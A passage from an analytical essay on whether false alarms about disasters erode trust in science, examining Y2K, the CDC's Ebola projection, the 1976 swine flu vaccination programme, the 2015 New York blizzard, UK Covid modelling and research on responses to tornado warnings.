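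The review is good evidence that critics exaggerate, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases came from critics' lists, not from a sample of all regulations, so 4 in 88 isn't an error rate for regulators. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. It counts every undecided case in the regulators' favor, and it treats acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, even though most forests were not known to have suffered. An exaggerated warning of a small but real danger would therefore never count as a false alarm.

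Some undecided cases may later turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner left open whether mobile phones cause brain cancer, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found, with moderate certainty, that they probably don't.

A study of regulators can reasonably leave out alarms that produced no regulation, but this excludes some cases that matter for trust in science. Hansen and Tickner excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because health agencies never acted on it. Parents did, and vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell.

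They also argue that a false alarm is not necessarily a mistake. Even in hindsight, they do not find it obvious that vaccinating against swine flu was an overreaction, because the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the tendency of successful precautions to make the original warning look mistaken. But prevention doesn't always have this effect. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes an imaginary civilisation that watches for asteroids and periodically deflects one, so its citizens can see what they are paying for. The paradox is strongest when outsiders can't see the disaster that was prevented.

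The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the usual example. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

Programmers could partly check whether year 2000 repairs were needed by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Their repairs certainly prevented some failures. One unrepaired fault, in a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, led to wrong Down's syndrome test results for 154 pregnant women.

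It is much less clear that the repairs prevented a general collapse. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small organisations that had prepared little did about as well as those that had prepared a lot. Those that prepared little may have benefited from software companies' fixes to widely used products, and many depended less on computers. But if the most frightening forecasts had been right, they should still have suffered visibly more. The warnings about particular faults were sound, but for minor systems it would probably have been better to wait and see which ones broke than to repair them all in advance.

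In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a numerical projection of the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone up to 20 January 2015, which can be compared with the outcome. The CDC assumed no further interventions and no change in people's behaviour.

| Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| CDC projection, in reported cases | 550,000 |
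| CDC projection, corrected for unreported cases | 1.4 million |
| Cases actually reported | About 19,000 |

The press mostly quoted 1.4 million, but the fair comparison is between the projected and actual numbers of reported cases. The actual number was about 3% of the projection, some 530,000 fewer cases.

The foreign aid effort explains little of Liberia's share of this gap. New cases there were already falling in the autumn, before most of the new foreign treatment centres opened. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the eleven units the US military built treated only 28 Ebola patients. Liberians had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick, and they and existing aid groups were isolating more patients. The CDC's projection assumed none of these changes, so this part of the gap isn't evidence against the projection.

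But 550,000 would probably have been too high even if nobody had changed anything. The CDC estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, and the forecast depends heavily on which figure is used. Over the 119 days from publication to 20 January, doubling every 20 days multiplies cases by about 60, and doubling every 15 days by about 240. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues also found in 2015 that cases within individual districts grew more slowly than steady doubling would imply, perhaps because the virus spread mainly among relatives and neighbours and ran out of people to infect.

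The response, including what ordinary people did, explains part of the gap, and the model's assumption of steady doubling explains another part, but nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. The CDC had also published a more hopeful scenario, in which the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or otherwise isolated by late December. Liberia came much closer to that scenario, and was reporting only a handful of new cases a week by 20 January. Journalists who reported only the largest number left out the half of the forecast that showed what people could do.

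### Whether any failed warning can be excused

The main objection to this view is that it seems to excuse anyone whose warning fails. They can always say that they only meant a 5% chance, or that the warning prevented the disaster. They can also defend a warning based on a tiny probability by describing a larger loss. If the loss is a million times the cost of precaution, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify acting, and nobody can tell whether the true chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

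The usual reply is that calibration can be checked over many forecasts. If a forecaster's 5% warnings are accurate, the event should follow about five in every hundred of them. If the warnings are also independent, the chance of an unbroken run of false alarms falls below one in twenty only when the run reaches 59.

Even a short run of false alarms should change people's minds a little. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine, comparing the theory that each new weapon the West sends carries a 2% chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of the 2% theory to 48.5% after three new weapons and no nuclear attack. By the same arithmetic, it would fall to 27% after fifty weapons and 12% after a hundred. If the first theory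 had instead been that the chance was 50% each time, its probability would fall to 11% after only three. People who warn of a small chance of disaster can therefore use expected-value reasoning to defend their false alarms for only so long, and those who warn of a large chance can do so for less time.

This works only if the forecaster gives a number and a date in advance. A useful forecaster also has to give higher odds on the nights when wolves come. If wolves come on 5% of nights, a boy who announces a 5% chance every evening without looking will be perfectly calibrated but useless. Michael Plant, commenting on Woods's parable, distinguished between a boy who says each day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening and one who cries that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. He thought it understandable that villagers would ignore the second boy, as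 people ignore car alarms.

Forecasts of one-off events can't be checked this way. Checking is already hard for volcanoes, because most have erupted too few times under observation for anyone to estimate rates of false alarms and misses well. For a disaster that could happen only once, such as human extinction caused by AI, there is no series of outcomes. The warner may be right, but no number of years without the disaster will show whether the probability was 5% or 0.05% unless the warner also said how the risk was spread over time.

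Garfinkel (2022) argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that, over time, most of what people still worry about will be the risks that are hardest to check, whether or not those are the most dangerous. Suppose someone hears of several possible threats to humanity and gives each a 10% chance of being real. Each threat that becomes possible to analyse clearly has about a 90% chance of looking less worrying, while the threats that nobody can analyse stay at around 10%. People who warn of such threats can be asked for predictions that will come due sooner, but a forecaster who does well on those may still be badly wrong about the event itself.

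## The view that the policy response does the damage

Most people never check a forecast, but they notice what the authorities do because of it, such as closing a school, stopping the trains or offering an injection. On this view, people resent having their lives disrupted for a danger that never came, and they blame scientists only because officials claim to have followed the science.

This view leads to different predictions from the cry-wolf view. If the policy does the damage, a failed forecast should do little harm when the response to it placed little burden on people, and a burdensome policy should cause resentment even when the forecast was right.

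The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. explained how scientists get drawn into such quarrels in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He described four roles they can take. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others, and a science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, and an honest broker sets out the range of options and what is known about each. Pielke thought all four legitimate, but he objected to "stealth issue advocacy", his term for scientists arguing for a policy while claiming only to report facts.

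Pielke contrasted decisions about a tornado with decisions about abortion. People in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so a good forecast nearly settles what they should do. No amount of information settles a dispute about abortion, because people disagree about values. Trouble starts when officials treat a choice between values, such as how much schooling to give up to protect the old, as if information could settle it. They have a motive, since a minister who presents a decision as a scientific finding doesn't have to defend it. In the spring of 2020, British ministers said repeatedly that they were following the science.

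In *Policy overreaction* (2012), the Israeli political scientist Moshe Maor defined overreactions as policies that impose objective or perceived social costs without offsetting objective or perceived benefits. This is wider than a definition based only on the evidence available at the time, because a sensible precaution can qualify if people come to see it as a waste. His definition therefore helps predict resentment but is a poor guide to who was at fault. Maor later argued that officials sometimes overreact deliberately, because a dramatic response can serve their political goals.

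Assigning fault in a particular case requires knowing what the forecasters predicted, including their stated odds and assumptions, who chose the response, and whether that choice was reasonable given what was known at the time.

### Swine flu, 1976

The US swine flu programme is unusually well documented because the next health secretary commissioned an account of it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decisions from files and interviews.

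In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested up to 500 recruits had caught it. But investigators found no human-to-human spread in the surrounding towns, at other camps or abroad.

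The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. One leading flu specialist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others put the chance between 2% and 20%, but did not share their estimates until Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. CDC staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because a shot takes two weeks to work and they expected air travellers to spread the virus faster than clinics could respond.

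David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended a programme to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He called the decision "go or no go". Vaccine makers needed an answer within about two weeks, while they could still get enough eggs to grow the virus. The decision to give the injections could have waited, but Sencer combined it with the decision to make the vaccine.

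On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official told him that the probability was unknown. Mathews took this to mean more than zero, and reasoned that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too small to spend money on. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He presented a pandemic as certain, although most advisers had put the chance at 20% or less five days earlier and there had been no new evidence since.

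One of President Ford's aides saw the memo as "a gun to our head", because rejecting it would have led to a leak. Ford wanted to hear from scientists, and on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. When he asked for a show of hands, every hand went up, and when he asked for objections, he heard none. One expert later regretted not saying that they should wait until the threat was real. Ford then walked to the press room with Salk and Sabin and announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that Ford, who was campaigning for his party's nomination, had no credibility to spare and had to borrow it.

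Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died after getting shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The vaccine turned out not to have caused the deaths. Officials had expected coincidental deaths but had not prepared the public for them, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had found one new human case that they couldn't trace directly to pigs. Doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. When a quick survey in eleven states suggested that vaccination raised the risk, officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, or 20 deaths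 among 40 million people.

#### Was it an overreaction?

The advisers' private odds ranged from 2% to 20%. If that range applied separately to the virus spreading and to its being as deadly as in 1918, the chance of both was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. If such a pandemic would have killed a million Americans, a rough estimate of the expected toll is between 400 and 40,000 deaths. Spending $135 million on a vaccine was therefore defensible over most of that range.

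The case for injecting everyone before a second outbreak was much weaker. Vaccinating all 213 million people would have caused about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. Officials did not know about this risk, but Alexander's view that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies would have covered it. A stockpile would have avoided those deaths, but it would have taken time to use. State officials who doubted the threat told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. CDC staff thought that was too slow. The advisers never fully debated the point because Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not encourage it.

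The lack of a probability estimate also made the programme hard to stop. Every month without a case should have lowered the odds of a pandemic, but officials couldn't revise down a probability they had called "unknown". As long as advisers told Ford that a pandemic was still possible, he had no grounds for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended that officials decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead.

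Thirty years later, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that when lives are at stake it is better to err towards overreaction, and that the direct cost of $137 million was tiny beside that of a pandemic. They conceded that the decision to start injections was open to serious question, and that Ford's prominent role had been a mistake because it made the programme look political. They also blamed a member of Mathews's staff for invoking the 1918 pandemic, which they said the CDC had played down, although the second fact in Sencer's own memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans.

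Neustadt and Fineberg thought the lasting damage among the general public was small, though they said nobody had good information. The damage was greater among doctors, journalists and members of Congress, who remembered the programme as a fiasco. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". When the next administration proposed a modest flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

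The case only partly supports this view, because the forecast that reached the president overstated what the experts believed, and the head of a scientific agency both wrote the forecast and chose the policy.

### The New York snowstorm of January 2015

Forecast and policy are easier to separate for a blizzard that largely missed New York City. The National Weather Service had predicted 46 to 91 cm of snow for the city (18 inches to 3 feet), but Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the storm passed 50 to 75 miles off its predicted track. DW's *New York officials apologize for Juno forecast* gave early totals of almost 20 cm in Central Park and 28 cm at LaGuardia airport. About 85 miles east of Central Park, 61 cm (24 inches) fell.

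Scientists outside the Weather Service judged the forecast leniently. Fountain (2015) explained in *Snowstorm's Forecast Was Mostly Right, Even if It Felt Wrong* that the amount of snow changed so steeply over a short distance that a small error in the storm's track caused a large error in the city's snowfall forecast. Most forecasters had relied on a European computer model with the better average record, but this time the American model was right.

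The most drastic response was to close the subway overnight, the first closure for snow in its 110 years. WNYC's *MTA Had Plan to Keep Subways Running Despite Heavy Snow* (2015) describes the transit agency's 360-page winter plan, which called for underground trains to keep running in a snow emergency. At noon on 26 January the agency's chairman said he was very confident that they would run that night. About four hours later, though the forecast hadn't materially changed, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced the closure. City Hall heard only moments before the public, according to WNYC's *Cuomo Sprung Subway Shutdown on NYC* (2015).

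The forecast was wrong for the city, but it didn't require closing the subway. The agency had planned to keep underground trains running even in three feet of snow. Closing schools and roads was reasonable given what officials knew, but closing the subway is harder to defend. Cuomo's supporters could point to a December 2010 storm that trapped some 40 trains, one of them with passengers for nearly ten hours. The chairman also said afterwards that running a reduced service while clearing the tracks would have been too complicated.

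Cuomo said it was always better to overreact to severe weather, partly because doing so improves readiness, according to CBS News' *Blizzard 2015* (2015). That can't be right as a general rule, since it ignores the downsides of precaution. Overreacting does make sense for a politician who expects more blame for one stranded train than for a needless closure, which was how a local transit blogger explained the decision. This is close to the deliberate overreaction that Maor described.

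Yet Gary Szatkowski, a forecaster at the Weather Service's office in Mt. Holly, New Jersey, offered his "deepest apologies" on Twitter to decision-makers and the public, while the governor and the mayor defended what they had done. Many people on social media supported him, so the apology may have done him more good than harm.

### Covid-19 projections in Britain

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published the most influential projection of the pandemic. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and Nedjati-Gilani, 2020) estimated 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. When the UK government published the paper, it said the modelling had informed policy in Britain and other countries. The government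 asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown a week later.

Ferguson's team also projected much lower tolls for "suppression", in which the government would switch strict measures on and off according to the number of intensive-care cases. In its December 2021 projections for the Omicron variant, SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the British government, assumed that England would keep only its existing "Plan B" measures, such as masks and working from home.

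| Projection | Assumption | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial, March 2020 | No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 deaths in Great Britain | About 190,000 deaths in the UK by March 2022, with lockdowns |
| Imperial, March 2020 | Suppression with all four measures, at the highest infectiousness modelled | 12,000 to 48,000 deaths in two years | The same 190,000 |
| SPI-M-O, December 2021 | Plan B only | Peak of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day | 262 deaths reported in England on one day of the expected peak week |
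| SPI-M-O, December 2021 | Plan B only | Peak of 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day | A little over 2,000 a day in England |

The first row is not a failed forecast, because it assumed Britain would do nothing, and Britain acted. The second row gives critics a better case, but the projected toll under suppression was far too low rather than too high. Even that comparison is not a clean test, because Britain never followed the model's rules for switching measures on and off, and more infectious variants later appeared.

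Ferguson's team did not estimate the social and economic costs of suppression. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether suppression was possible in the long term and whether those costs could be reduced. The cost-loss rule requires both a probability and a cost, so nobody could have derived a policy from the paper alone. An emergency lockdown was a reasonable choice in March 2020 because hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed. Ferguson's team did not answer the separate question of whether to keep schools closed months later.

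#### Omicron

Omicron is a better test of the view because England did almost exactly what the scenarios assumed. The government kept Plan B and added no restrictions, so a lockdown cannot have averted the projected deaths. The lowest projection for deaths, in a briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), was more than twice the number in the table.

The modellers' short-range forecast did much better. In advice from December 2021, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), they expected between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day in England by the end of the year. Admissions were about 2,000 a day by then, at the top of the range. Many of those patients had already caught the virus when the modellers made the forecast, so it depended much less on how severe Omicron was.

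Severity was the main source of error in the Omicron projections. SPI-M-O (2021) published scenarios in which Omicron was 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as severe as the earlier Delta variant. The modellers argued that a mild Omicron would have to be more infectious to explain its rapid growth, so hospitals would still face 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day at the peak without further measures. That reasoning was sensible, but the result was still too high. People may also have seen fewer others before Christmas without being told to.

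The government usually described SPI-M-O's medium-term projections as "not forecasts or predictions". That is a fair description of a conditional projection, but here the conditions largely held and the projections were still wrong. The scenarios also came without probabilities, so readers could not tell whether 6,000 deaths a day was likely or nearly impossible.

If the policy response does the damage, the Omicron forecasts should have caused little anger, since England imposed no new restrictions. Critics of lockdowns were angry anyway, but partly about policy. *Why Sage got Omicron wrong* (The Spectator Australia, 2022) opened by saying that the advice had very nearly led to a lockdown. A magazine article is also weak evidence of how the wider public felt.

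### *In Covid's Wake*

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against the pandemic response in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argued that governments abandoned their own plans in early 2020. A 2019 review by the World Health Organization, for example, had found the evidence for most social measures weak and had advised against ever quarantining people exposed to flu. Macedo and Lee also found that before vaccines arrived, US states with longer lockdowns did not have fewer Covid deaths than states with lighter rules. The harms, such as lost schooling, fell heavily on poorer families, while many professionals who favoured the measures could work from home.

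Macedo and Lee also charged that experts and officials stifled debate. In October 2020, three academics proposed in the Great Barrington Declaration that governments protect the vulnerable and let everyone else live normally. Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, privately called for a swift and devastating rebuttal. Macedo and Lee thought scientists had claimed authority over questions of value that belonged to the public, which is essentially Pielke's complaint.

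Critics reply that comparing states can't show that lockdowns failed. The virus reached the north-eastern states first, and governors there imposed strict rules because people were already dying. Many people also stayed at home before any order, so a small difference between states with and without orders doesn't mean distancing was useless. Countries that acted early, such as New Zealand and Norway, had far fewer deaths before vaccination than the United States. Critics add that the earlier plans were written for flu and did not all reject closures. US guidance from 2007 recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks in a severe pandemic. They also argue that the Declaration, which appeared just before the deadliest winter of the pandemic and with vaccines only weeks away, never explained convincingly how to isolate the vulnerable.

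A study of US states by Bollyky and colleagues in *The Lancet* (2023) partly supports each side. States that used more protective mandates had lower infection rates, but vaccination had the clearest link with fewer deaths.

The critics have the better argument about what the state comparisons prove. Macedo and Lee are more convincing about how governments decided, since few governments published any weighing of the costs of long closures against the benefits. That does not show that closures caused people to lose trust. Trust in scientists fell in the United States during the pandemic, but reactions to changing advice or to partisan attacks would have lowered it at about the same time.

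### What the British public thought of the modellers

McCabe and Donnelly (2023) surveyed 504 people in July 2021 for *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*. Respondents came from an online panel chosen to resemble the UK population. They described their views during the pandemic and, from memory, before it.

| Online panel, July 2021 | Before the pandemic (recalled) | During the pandemic |
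|---|---|---|
| Aware that models informed health policy | 27% | 74% |
| Average rating of models' reliability for policy, out of 10 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| High trust in government health advice | 26% | 17% |
| No trust in government health advice | 10% | 25% |

More people had heard of modelling, and they thought it slightly more reliable, while trust in the government's advice fell. Many respondents wrote that they trusted the scientists and not the politicians, and a common complaint was that the government had not listened to its scientists enough. This is consistent with people blaming policymakers, and it contradicts the idea that officials successfully pass the blame to scientists.

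McCabe and Donnelly also recruited 202 people through Twitter, mostly from accounts linked to researchers. In that group, the share with no trust in government advice rose from 10% to 38%, and 26% thought models were less reliable than before, compared with 15% of the panel. The people who followed the subject most closely had lost more confidence. But these respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent even other Twitter users. The survey took place months before the Omicron projections.

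Another survey found a less clear separation. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov poll of 2,025 adults in England in November 2020, as the second lockdown began. People reported less trust in scientific information about the virus than they remembered having in March. But the question about March described the information as coming from "the Government, news outlets etc.", so some respondents may have been judging those sources rather than the science. In both surveys, people may also have misremembered their earlier trust.

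### When forecasters choose the policy

Blaming only the policy lets forecasters off too easily if they campaigned for it. When the Imperial paper came out, Ferguson said in a press statement, quoted by Truth or Fiction (2020), that more intensive and "socially disruptive interventions will therefore be required". The paper concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Both statements go beyond epidemiology, because whether a measure is required depends on what people are willing to give up to prevent deaths. Someone who recommends a lockdown shares responsibility for it, and can't later claim to have only supplied the numbers.

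Ferguson's defenders can say that March 2020 was close to Pielke's tornado. Almost everyone wanted to keep hospitals from collapsing, and an expert who foresaw a collapse and recommended nothing would have failed the public in a different way. This defence is weaker for later measures, because people disagreed much more about school closures in 2021 than about the first lockdown.

Sencer went much further than Ferguson. Neustadt and Fineberg thought he believed it was his job to make elected superiors do the right thing, and so acted as a salesman when he should have been a technician laying out the data. An honest broker would have reported the 2% to 20% range and presented making the vaccine and injecting people with it as separate choices. Mathews would probably still have bought the vaccine, since he thought a 2% chance was enough to force a politician to act. But he and Ford could then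 have delayed the injections without appearing to overrule the experts.

Officials can also be partly responsible for the forecasts, because they influence which scenarios modellers examine. In December 2021 the editor of *The Spectator* asked Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, why a set of Omicron scenarios left out the possibility that the variant was milder. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." If ministers ask only about outcomes that might require action, the published range will look frightening however careful the modellers are.

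Larsen and Kraay (2024), in *Transparent transmission models for informing public health policy*, want policymakers to tell modellers and the public what they are trying to achieve and what threshold would count as success. Their example is a model that Australian researchers built with the government to plan reopening. Larsen and Kraay praised the work, but could not tell from its figures why the plan called for vaccinating 70% of people rather than 60%. They suspected that the choice partly reflected aims the model did not measure, such as limiting the economic and social harm of lockdowns.

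## Whether people stop heeding warnings after false alarms

The cry-wolf view predicts that people who have lived through more false alarms will do less to protect themselves when the next warning comes, because false alarms make warnings less credible. Its critics think fear of false alarms is the greater danger, but their argument holds only if this effect is small enough for frequent warnings to be worthwhile. Researchers have looked for the effect in experiments, casualty records and surveys of people who live with tornado warnings. Most found a small effect or none, and the main exception comes from the casualty records.

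### Salting roads and buying protection

Breznitz mostly measured how frightened people were after a cancelled threat, while the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn measured what people did. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 students at the University of Washington played the role of a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. Some students had a computer aid that advised salting whenever the chance of freezing passed a certain threshold.

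For one group, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and for another, 38 of 56 were (68%). The second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn judged the effect moderate and concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

The second group also received eleven more recommendations, only two of which were right, so the difference in quality may have been easier to notice than four percentage points suggests. If both groups faced the same weather, acting on those eleven cost $11,000 and saved $10,000, a net loss of $1,000. The advice as a whole was still worth following, because acting on all 56 recommendations cost $56,000, while ignoring them all would have brought $90,000 in penalties. Students who grew wary of the aid had noticed a real decline in its quality,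 but they lost money by reacting to that decline.

*Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, notes that LeClerc and Joslyn found no evidence that a lower false alarm ratio significantly raised compliance. A stricter threshold for issuing warnings also means that more frosts arrive without one, which may cancel any gain. Telling students the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

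In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) tested false alarms and misses separately on 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant played ten seasons online. In every season they held 500 points, worth £5, which they lost if the climate was extreme and they had no protection. They saw a forecast probability, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and then named the most they would pay for protection. Their earnings depended on one season picked at random.

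A third of the participants got accurate forecasts. Another third got forecasts that overstated the risk in about half of the first nine seasons, and the rest got forecasts that understated it just as often. The false alarm ratio over those seasons was about 25% for the first group and 58% for the second. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared the offers.

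| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms cut the offers that followed a warning by 8%. If one person were picked at random from each of the first two groups, the one who had seen more false alarms would have made the lower offer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if false alarms had no effect. Misses raised the offers that followed no warning by 19%. They also raised offers after a warning, which the researchers had not expected. Both kinds of error lowered people's stated trust in the forecasts, yet people who had experienced misses spent more on protection.

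The participants had reason to react more strongly. In the second group, an extreme season followed only about 42% of warnings, so a risk-neutral person who knew that record would have offered about 210 points, but the group offered 305. Nine seasons is a short record, and nobody had told the participants how accurate the forecasts were, but they were clearly more forgiving than the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", who give up on the boy after two false alarms.

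False alarms in the first three seasons lowered people's final offer about as much as those in the last three, while recent misses affected it more than early ones. The forecast probability had a larger effect than either kind of error, and people who had seen many false alarms still raised their offers when that probability was higher.

Random assignment makes this the best evidence that false alarms cause people to do less. Its weakness is that a screen told every participant how each season had turned out, which nobody does for real warnings. Trainor and colleagues point out that the US National Weather Service has no way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

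### Counting tornado deaths

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) gives the largest estimate of harm. Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over other areas and periods. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio during those years had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

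Suppose that half of the people in a tornado's path take shelter and that shelter saves all of them, so only the unsheltered die. For deaths to rise by 12%, the unsheltered share would have to grow from 50% to 56%, and for a rise of 29% it would have to reach about 65%. The share would have to grow even more if shelter sometimes fails.

That would be a big change, and false alarms may not be the whole cause. Simmons and Sutter controlled for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. But forecasters may issue more false alarms where storms are hard to interpret, and their correct warnings there may also be vaguer. People in those places would then be in more danger even if they believed every warning.

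Deaths can also have little to do with whether people believe warnings. On 22 January 2017, two tornadoes killed 16 people in southern Georgia, 11 of them in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. One tornado struck at 3:30 a.m. The local Weather Service office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day, so an analyst who knew only the number of deaths and warnings might have blamed warning fatigue.

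Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors in the two towns about three weeks later. They looked for complacency, which they took to mean ignoring a threat and being unwilling to prepare for it. They found that people had instead kept track of the threat, judged it and responded as it changed, but that many had nowhere safe to go. The interviews could not include the people who died, who may have behaved differently.

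Even taken at face value, the casualty figures don't support issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

### Asking people who live with tornado warnings

Surveys give more direct evidence of how people decide. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, matched a large regional survey with the Weather Service's records. People's experience of errors partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. People who thought the warnings were less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to choose protective action when the survey described a hypothetical warning.

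This is the clearest support for the cry-wolf view as its proponents describe it, but because each link is only partial, the overall connection between errors and responses may be weak. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.3 and nothing else connected them, errors and responses would have a correlation of only 0.027. The middle link may also run in the opposite direction, because someone who already distrusts a government agency may assume that its warnings are inaccurate. The responses in the last link are also what people said they would do.

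Within about a month of a tornado or a warning, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. They found lower rates of protective action, including sheltering, in counties with higher false alarm ratios. They called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but urged significant caution in interpreting it.

That caution is justified because the respondents came from 17 events, each in a single county or town, so the survey contains at most 17 different false alarm records. The events ranged from a violent tornado in Riley County, Kansas, to a warning in Denver that no tornado followed. Other differences between those places, such as how frightening the storm looked, could produce the same pattern. Residents also greatly underestimated the false alarm rate they were supposedly responding to. About 65% rated false alarms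 in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of these places had false alarm ratios above 50%.

A much larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states in the summer of 2016, about a thousand of them in mobile homes. On average, respondents lived in counties where about 87% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false. They were asked how frequent false alarms were, from 0 for "never" to 100 for "certainly", and their average answer was about 39. Their answers had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with their county's actual false alarm ratio. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on an alert.

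Lim and colleagues also reported a result that puzzled them and contradicts the cry-wolf view. Respondents who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have taken action. The causation may run the other way, since someone who goes down to the basement at every warning is more likely to notice how often nothing happens than someone who ignores warnings.

Few respondents seemed to resent false alarms. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% also said they would look for more information before deciding what to do, which wastes time when a tornado is minutes away. People are poor judges of how they will behave, so neither figure is strong evidence. Their reasons for not acting in the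 past are more useful. From a list of reasons, 1,341 people chose that the storm had not seemed a threat, 868 that earlier experience suggested they were safe, and only 459 that they had not believed the alert was accurate.

### Why the tornado surveys disagree

The survey by Lim and colleagues covered one region, where nearly all warnings are false. Trainor and colleagues sampled places as different as Oklahoma, Minnesota and the Bronx. Both teams could be right if people respond less when the false alarm ratio rises from 50% to 75% but hardly notice a rise from 80% to 95%.

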